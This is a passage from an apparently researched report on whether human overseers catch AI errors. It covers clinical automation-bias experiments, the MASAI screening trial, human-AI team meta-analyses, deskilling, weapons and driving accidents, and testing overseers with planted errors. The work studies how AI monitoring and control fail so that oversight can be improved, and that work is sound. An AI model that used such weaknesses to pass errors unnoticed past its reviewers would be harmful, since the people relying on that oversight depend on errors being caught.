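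In the last block every output was wrong, so 58% is also the detection rate. A patient would have been much better off with these physicians than with the broken AI alone. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and would have done better on its own, with 10 errors per 100 cases compared with about 19 for the physicians using it. The physicians must have replaced at least one in ten of its right answers with a wrong one, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

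How much the AI misled participants in the last block depends on how well they would have done without it. If they could have classified 60% of heart sounds correctly unaided, the broken AI caused few new mistakes, and they had mainly lost the help of a good one. If they could have classified 75%, it caused many. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong but may also have made the cases harder.

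Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said so. This result is directly relevant to Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to detect malfunctions.

A small decline in an AI's accuracy is hard for one doctor to notice. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and a doctor who would be right 70% of the time alone makes mistakes independently of the AI. Over 20 cases, the doctor would disagree about seven times with an AI that is right 90% of the time and about nine times with one that is right 60% of the time. The doctor would probably not notice that difference, but a hospital that pooled 1,000 cases would see disagreements rise from about 340 to 460. The complete failure should have been easier to spot, because the same doctor would then disagree with the AI in about 14 of 20 cases.

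The experiment also tested the popular remedy of making doctors commit to their own view before they see the AI's answer. This did not improve performance. In the last block, doctors who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians in total, some of that gap may be luck. Still, the result counts against the common assumption that people who have already made up their minds are harder to mislead, an assumption that also seems plausible for the aircraft-identification task. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites an earlier trial in which a similar technique failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

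The researchers call their findings initial evidence. They tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most real systems do.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), measured how often radiologists correct a wrong suggestion. The details here come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

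The last column of the table is calculated from these results. It shows how many ratings would be wrong after review if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, as in the main part of the experiment. Accepting every suggestion would leave 30 wrong ratings per 100.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Wrong ratings per 100 after review |
|---|---|---|---|
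| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29 |

Only the very experienced radiologists were more accurate than the suggestions, and the improvement was slight. If they had accepted wrong suggestions and rejected right ones at the same rates, but fewer than about 28% of the suggestions had been wrong, they too would have introduced more errors than they corrected. In the same session, the radiologists accepted too many wrong suggestions and rejected nearly one in five right ones.

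These figures are a poor guide to how many cancers a clinic would miss. Two neighbouring ratings on the scale may lead to the same treatment, and the radiologists' decisions had no consequences for a patient. The experiment also compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion. As in other laboratory studies, errors were far more common than they would be at work.

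### Later experiments

Experience did more to protect radiologists from AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI marked a healthy vessel as suspicious, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as normal, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal with or without AI. There were only ten such scans and three readers in each group.

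Doctors may find it harder to resist the opposite error, in which the AI fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers and 60 examinations. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They seem to have taken an unmarked image to be normal.

In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Telling overseers that AI makes mistakes may therefore miss part of the problem, which is that people find it hard to judge advice on a question they are unsure about.

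The AI Act relies on training, but the evidence on training is thin. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, half received a language model's suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. The course did not make them immune to the errors, but it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Employers also cannot assume that doctors will learn from experience. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) concludes that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

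### The MASAI trial

The best evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

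| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all these cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom radiologists cleared. Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis of the trial that the reading workload fell by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, there were about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

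The trial's main outcome was the number of cancers that appear between screenings, known as interval cancers, because they include those that radiologists overlooked. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to count screening with AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the result narrowly met that test.

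The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it makes AI screening look slightly better than it is. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers may have been caught at the next screening anyway, or may never have made the woman ill. Finding a cancer earlier can save a life, but the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

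### What the radiologists contributed

The MASAI trial compared mammogram readings by radiologists using AI with readings by radiologists alone. It tested the software, the marks on the images, the rule for second readings and the radiologists together. The trial is good evidence that Swedish clinics can adopt this arrangement without missing more cancers. But no group of women had their mammograms read only by software, so the trial cannot show how many cancers would have been missed, or how many healthy women would have been recalled, without radiologists.

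Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI read it separately, so researchers could compare combinations of readers for the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and that AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The ratio of these figures suggests that the radiologist added about 6% to the number of cancers the AI found alone.

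However, even "AI alone" involved people. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists discussed a mammogram at a consensus conference if its AI score was high enough. The 6% therefore measures the value of an additional first reader, not of all human involvement. It also doesn't count false alarms, which the extra reader may have increased.

Researchers could learn more from MASAI's own records, which should contain each mammogram's score and the radiologists' decision. They could count the cancers that the software scored low but a radiologist found, then subtract those that it scored high but a radiologist dismissed. Unlike in bail cases, researchers can see the outcome whichever way the radiologist decided, although a slow-growing cancer in a woman who wasn't recalled may not appear for years. Radiologists can probably add something, since only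 45% of interval cancers in Norwegian data from the software version used in MASAI had received the top score.

### When people and AI do better together

Many laboratory experiments test only whether AI helps people, but some also test the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023 and covering medicine and many other tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better separately, the people or the AI.

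The result depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In an experiment with the same design but using bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

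That complicates the case for a legal duty of oversight. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement many oversight rules are written for. Organisations usually buy software because they expect it to outperform their staff, and adding a person tended to reduce accuracy when the AI outperformed the person.

An update in October 2026 reached the same conclusion with almost entirely different studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which yielded 1,955 results. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The agents may have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 at each stage.

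Doctors using AI can score far below the AI working alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, a model now far behind the best, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%.

The averages are a weak guide to any particular workplace because results varied enormously between experiments. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination of person and AI, because it uses whichever of the two did better alone in each experiment, which is partly luck. Pooling hundreds of experiments does not make short tasks with students and online recruits representative of medical practice. The 2026 update also excluded simple predictive models, so it is better evidence about chatbots than about the software in MASAI.

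### How an AI can help overall and still mislead

Doctors working with AI can get good results in a trial and still detect errors poorly in an experiment. An invented example of 1,000 women with cancer illustrates this, using the 71% and 39% from the eye-tracking study.

| | Radiologists without AI | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cancers that the AI marks | find 669 | find 765 |
| 100 cancers that the AI misses | find 71 | find 39 |
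| All 1,000 | find 740 | find 804 |

The AI makes radiologists much worse at finding the cancers it misses, yet they find 64 more cancers overall because it is usually right. The totals are close to the sensitivities in MASAI. A trial reporting only the bottom row and an experiment reporting only the row above it would both be correct. The bottom row doesn't show how much the radiologists add, because the AI marked 900 of the cancers. The radiologists would still be worth having if they prevented enough false alarms.

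The kind of advice also matters. A mark on a mammogram directs a radiologist to a spot that takes seconds to inspect. Sánchez suggests that checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much work as reaching one independently. This could explain why AI helped in screening but not in the GPT-4 trial, though nobody has tested it directly.

Experiments can also reverse the direction of a result. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gave radiologists a set of cases with an unusually high proportion of cancers, and AI support lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and shortened the average double reading from 21 seconds to 13. In MASAI, sensitivity rose and specificity stayed the same. A different mix of cases, different software and the rule for second readings could each explain the difference.

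### Which evidence a regulator should ask for

A regulator deciding whether hospitals may use such a system should ask for a trial like MASAI. The law is meant to reduce harm, and an experiment with 27 radiologists cannot show whether patients are better off. Approval should cover only the arrangement that researchers tested, including the software version. In the Norwegian data, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but was no better at recognising interval cancers. Under MASAI's reading rule, such an update would change which women's mammograms a second radiologist reads.

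If the regulator also counts on radiologists to protect patients when the software fails, it needs evidence that they can detect failures. A trial in which the software works normally provides little of this evidence, even if many women take part. The heart-sound experiment provides some, and its results are discouraging. The history of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also discouraging. Sánchez recounts an independent study of 38,455 hospital stays, which found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time and could not work out these rates from their own patients, but hospitals could if they compared alerts with diagnoses.

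A regulator should also ask how well the software performs without a doctor, wherever researchers can test this safely. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a proposal by a scholar named Price that developers test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians and that experts audit random samples once it is in use. Such testing is possible for some tasks. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist's review. It found 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease. If a doctor's review could not improve on figures like these, requiring it would need a justification other than accuracy.

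### Whether long use erodes skill

Overseers can correct a system only while they can still do the task themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears down the abilities needed to oversee it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for when they must take over. Their paper is about AI agents and presents no new evidence, but researchers have begun to test the idea in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on a live video of the bowel.

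The most worrying result comes from Budzyń and colleagues, who studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at examinations done without it. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4%. The decline is large, but Sánchez notes that other changes over those months could explain it. Doctors may also have used the software more for some kinds of patient than others, which would change the mix of patients examined without it.

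Two other studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

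| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%, so a substantial loss of skill remains possible. The experienced doctors had not found more growths with the software, perhaps because they paid it little attention. Doctors who never rely on a tool have little reason to lose their skills.

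Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A decline may therefore disappear once doctors practise without help. That would reassure a hospital that withdraws the software more than an overseer who uses it every day.

The second study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a single centre for three years after it introduced the software. The doctors did not get worse at finding growths without it, and those who were already good at finding growths improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. The doctors may have improved because they gained three years of experience, which could hide some loss of skill.

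All three studies measured how well doctors work without AI, which is only part of the skill an overseer needs. A doctor might remain good at finding growths alone and still stop looking carefully at parts of the screen that the software hasn't marked. Testing for this would require comparing long-standing users with newcomers on growths that the software missed.

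## What accident and combat records show

For weapons, the main evidence from real use is what investigators and journalists find out after something has gone wrong. No army will randomly assign missile crews to fight a war with or without their software, the way a hospital can test diagnostic software in a trial.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode it identifies threats and a person gives the order to fire, while in automatic mode it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default because a ballistic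 missile leaves very little time for a decision.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the software mistook it for a radar-homing missile. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the 2004 report of the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry. They could see a track on a screen but not the aircraft. The Tornado did not answer the radio signal used to identify aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew had limited information about what else was in the air.

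The British board blamed several things besides the crew's decision. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were far too broad for the threat Iraq posed, and the crew's training had covered generic threats but not false alarms. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

In the F/A-18 case, by contrast, the software showed an incoming ballistic missile and a commander ordered the launchers made ready, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired without any further human decision.

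In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed the Patriot incidents to a series of human and machine failures. It criticised the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute the shootdowns to automation bias, which they say the Army instilled in its crews through doctrine and rote drills. The crews did trust wrong outputs, but the crew that shot down the Tornado may have had little reason not to. They had a minute to decide and no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, so only better training or contact with other units would have given them grounds for doubt.

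### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, an air defence system with much the same functions as Patriot, but the Navy preferred people to make the decisions. Several sailors worked on identifying each radar contact, and the captain decided whether to fire.

The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, according to the US military's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The ship's Aegis system recorded an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew told the captain it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

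Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Fogarty's findings support the narrower claim that the system supplied the correct altitude and code and the crew misread or misreported them. One operator reported a military code, probably because he had left his equipment aimed at the airport the airliner had come from, where it picked up another aircraft. The large screens did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from a small display and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing.

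Fogarty blamed stress, fixation on the expected attack and unconscious distortion of the data. He also blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly close to a battle. He concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's information. That is about as close as an accident report comes to comparing the crew with AI alone, and the comparison favors the AI. But Aegis had not recommended holding fire, so nobody knows what it would have done in a fully automatic mode.

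People who distrust their equipment may still fire. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty, but told crews who were short of time to assume that a contact without the correct response was an enemy. For some tasks, the Navy prefers that people don't intervene at all. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) cites the F/A-18 flight manual, which tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" during a catapult launch. Pilots keep their hands off the stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

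### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber required a safety driver to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Unlike the Patriot operators, who depended on the system for information, the driver could see the danger directly.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not predict her path correctly. It registered an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

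No driver could have responded to that warning in time. But the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg early enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing the drivers. The other factors the NTSB listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

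Other drivers have been similarly inattentive. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that the US road safety regulator examined nearly 1,000 crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching. In its initial investigations, the regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and it concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

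### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known evidence on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza comes from journalists. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They reported spending about 20 seconds on each junior suspect before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was male. They also described an internal check of several hundred names, in which Lavender had been right about 90% of the time.

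The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts could both be partly true, since officers might have treated the database as a list of targets, and some might have skipped the independent examination the army required. Logs showing how long each review took and what the reviewer opened would do much to resolve the dispute, but none are public.

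*How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that Israeli and American officers have formal authority to veto each target but work under conditions that make real control improbable. It cites the 90% accuracy figure as evidence. If that figure is right, the system got up to 3,700 of the 37,000 names wrong, but to assess the overseers we would need to know how many of those wrong names they removed. Officers who checked only the target's sex could remove only the wrong names that belonged to women. If women made up one in ten of the wrong names, those officers would catch at most 10% of the errors.

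These accounts seem to conflict with *Black Box Warfare*, the survey experiment in which Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from an AI. Both could be accurate, because the same people might approve a real target in seconds if they had more targets to review and a commander waiting for results. The six officers who chose to speak to journalists may also not be typical of other officers.

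The two sources also measure different things. The experiment compared intelligence from AI with intelligence from people, while the officers described how quickly they approved targets from one system. They might approve targets from a human analyst even faster. Neither source identifies which approvals were wrong, so neither can show how many errors Israeli overseers catch.

### The school in Minab

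On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 175 children and teachers. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that includes Anthropic's AI model Claude. Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, according to earlier reports cited by The Decoder.

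Many people therefore suspected that AI had picked the school. Küsters and Conradie wrote in April that this appeared "increasingly certain". Most reporting based on the military's own inquiry contradicts them. According to Gizmodo, officials told *The New York Times* that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error probably was. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed that information to US Central Command. The officials were anonymous and had an interest in how the public understood the strike, so their account isn't conclusive either.

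The school stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and officials who prepared the strike appear to have used out-of-date intelligence. Satellite images showed that walls and a separate entrance had been added. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old images with new ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems were not connected. If so, a person noticed the problem, but the information never led to a correction.

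AI could have contributed without choosing the target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also combines intelligence from many sources, identifies the unit best placed to strike and proposes how to attack. Opinio Juris' legal analysis *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried the faulty intelligence into operations faster and left less opportunity to verify it. This is plausible, but the opportunity to verify also depends on how many people reviewed the targets. Spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 42 people. The military has not disclosed how many people reviewed targets or how long they took.

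Official inquiries have established little about the role of AI. The public learned through the press of the Pentagon's preliminary finding that US forces were probably responsible for the Iran school strike. More than two dozen senators demanded the full findings in July, and a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still going on (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings are not known to have been published since. President Trump has expressed doubt that the missile was American.

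In September a United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It concluded that US forces had acted recklessly before striking the school and a sports centre in Lamerd (Ynet, 2026, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*). Forces can act recklessly whether a person or a machine proposes the target, so this conclusion does not show what part AI played.

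### What an accident file leaves out

A single well-documented failure refutes the claim that a person in charge will always catch a machine's errors. Accident records also reveal causes that an experiment might never include, such as an unread note or a warning that sounds too late to help. The records can also be used to test proposed remedies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon fires, with exceptions for urgent defence. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and the captain of the *Vincennes* nearly four, so having more than five seconds does not guarantee a correct decision.

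Accident records cannot provide a failure rate for human oversight, because they contain only the errors that overseers missed. Three accident reports would look the same whether the overseers caught three other errors, and so missed 50% of the total, or caught 2,997 others and missed 0.1%.

Even when the number of failures is known, the failure rate depends on what we divide it by. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 campaign while some 60 Patriot units were deployed, so the units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The table uses an illustrative figure of two million observations.

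| Two friendly aircraft shot down, out of | Rate |
|---|---|
| 11 engagements (nine missiles and two aircraft) | 18% |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | 0.005% |
| 2 million observations of friendly aircraft | 0.0001% |

The weapon looks dangerous going by the first figure and very reliable going by the last. None of the figures measures how often operators caught the software's errors, because nobody counted the times it misclassified a friendly aircraft and a person stopped the engagement. For AI-assisted targeting, even the total number of recommendations is usually secret.

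Accident records make last-minute human overrides look worse than they are, because a successful override leaves no accident to investigate. This weakens a popular conclusion from these cases, that such overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct a targeting system's errors. Michael Santoro, who argues for this conclusion in an article for the Modern War Institute, would have people set the system's balance between missed threats and civilian harm in advance, then watch for signs that the whole system is failing. The Patriot case fits his view, since the software's criteria were wrong before the crew saw the Tornado.

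Santoro also asks why a person with no more information than the system should be expected to do better. This objection is strong when the reviewer sees only the system's own data. But the Tempe driver had a clear view of the road, and the officers reviewing Minab could in principle have ordered new images.

Investigators' findings about blame need similar caution. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. Prosecutors treated the Tempe driver roughly this way, but the NTSB did not. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount how a faulty accounting system led Britain's Post Office to prosecute 736 people who ran local branches. Blame can also miss the people nearest to the decision, as in the *Vincennes* case, where the Pentagon disciplined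 none of the crew. A count of reports that mention "human error" would therefore partly measure what each investigator was able and willing to examine.

### Learning from near misses

Civil aviation records some of the errors that people catch. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed.

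The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report mistakes and dangerous situations confidentially. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. Its staff remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

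A similar scheme for AI overseers could collect accounts of wrong outputs that people caught and correct ones they nearly rejected. It would probably have helped with Minab, where an analyst had reportedly seen the changes years earlier. It would also cover more than serious-incident reports, such as those the AI Act will require, which are prompted by harm.

NASA warns that the number of confidential reports on a problem does not show how common it is. Reporting is voluntary, and people cannot report errors they did not notice. Airlines partly fill this gap by analysing flight recorder data from routine flights, which shows, for example, how often crews approach a runway too fast, whether or not anyone reports it. Targeting software could keep equally complete logs.

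### What a military would have to record

To estimate a detection rate, a military would need a record of every target its software proposed, including those officers rejected. Each entry should include the source and age of the intelligence, what the reviewer opened, how long the review took, and the decision and the reasons for it. It should also record whether the proposal came from software, an analyst or both, so that nobody would have to rely on anonymous officials to learn whether AI had proposed a school as a target.

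Someone outside the chain of command would then have to check random samples of both approved and rejected targets. Suppose the software proposes 10,000 targets in a year and officers reject 600. The auditors examine 400 approvals and find that eight, or 2%, were wrong. In their sample of rejections, 60% were justified. Across the year, officers therefore approved about 188 wrong targets and stopped about 360, a detection rate of about 66%. They also rejected about 240 valid targets.

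With only eight wrong approvals in the sample, the true detection rate could be from about 50% to 80%, so a military would need larger samples or several years of data. Auditors would also have trouble establishing the truth, because after a strike the building may be rubble in enemy territory, and the intelligence that misled the officers may mislead the auditors too. They would need evidence that the officers did not use, such as later images, witnesses and reports from aid organisations, and they should publish the number of cases they could not resolve.

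Most of this could remain secret. An inspector with security clearance could examine individual cases while the public saw only yearly figures: how many targets the software proposed, how many of those officers rejected, how long the typical review took and how many sampled decisions were wrong. A government might object that an enemy could learn even from these figures how fast its forces can strike. Publishing them a year or two late, as percentages, would reduce that risk and still let outsiders see whether the detection rate was closer to 10% or 90%.

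## Testing overseers with planted errors and using the AI Act's own records

Auditors who review past decisions can struggle to establish which ones were wrong. A tester who plants an error in an overseer's work already knows the right answer. Researchers have done this in laboratories, as with the wrong mammogram ratings, and airports do it every day. In Allegheny County, a software fault introduced errors by accident.

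### Fictional bombs in real bags

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and explosives. Real bombs are so rare that an airport cannot judge its screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that occasionally inserts the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. If the threat is fictional, the software immediately displays a message and removes it, and the screener examines the bag again. The software also alerts screeners when they miss a fictional threat, and records every hit and miss.

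The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 text by the psychologist Donald Broadbent on radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Many countries require TIP, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger. In the EU it is one of several measures that a national security programme can include. The recitals of an earlier EU regulation, reproduced by Lexploria, call for a minimum and a maximum share of bags with fictional threats, feedback to screeners, and a review of the requirements at least every two years. EU rules also require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold. In Britain, the government approves the set of images, according to the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software*. This approval should make it harder for an airport to improve its figures by choosing easy images.

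In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million fictional threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, if a low score has consequences for the individual.

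| Reliability | Images per screener, first half-year | Images per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers doubled because scores rose. Once most screeners catch over 90% of the images, it is hard to distinguish them by their scores. No screener saw as many as 728 images in the last half-year.

The scores were somewhat related to how well screeners detected real objects. The airport regularly tested screeners by sending people through security with prohibited items in their bags, and screeners caught 79% of them. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above average had almost 50% better odds of passing such a test, which would raise a 79% chance of passing to about 85%.

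However, screeners caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real objects, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real bombs. The scores also leave out false alarms. The airport's software recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and many of those rejections were justified, for example because a bottle of liquid was too large. The study covered a single airport that used TIP throughout, so it supports using TIP to measure screeners but does not show that TIP makes them better.

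### The same test for AI overseers

A welfare office could run a similar test by altering the software's recommendation so that it counts a claimant's income twice and refuses the benefit. The log would show whether the caseworker corrected it, and the office would withdraw the false recommendation before anyone received a letter. Mitchell and colleagues propose such tests for people who oversee AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. They call the planted errors canaries and suggest giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining.

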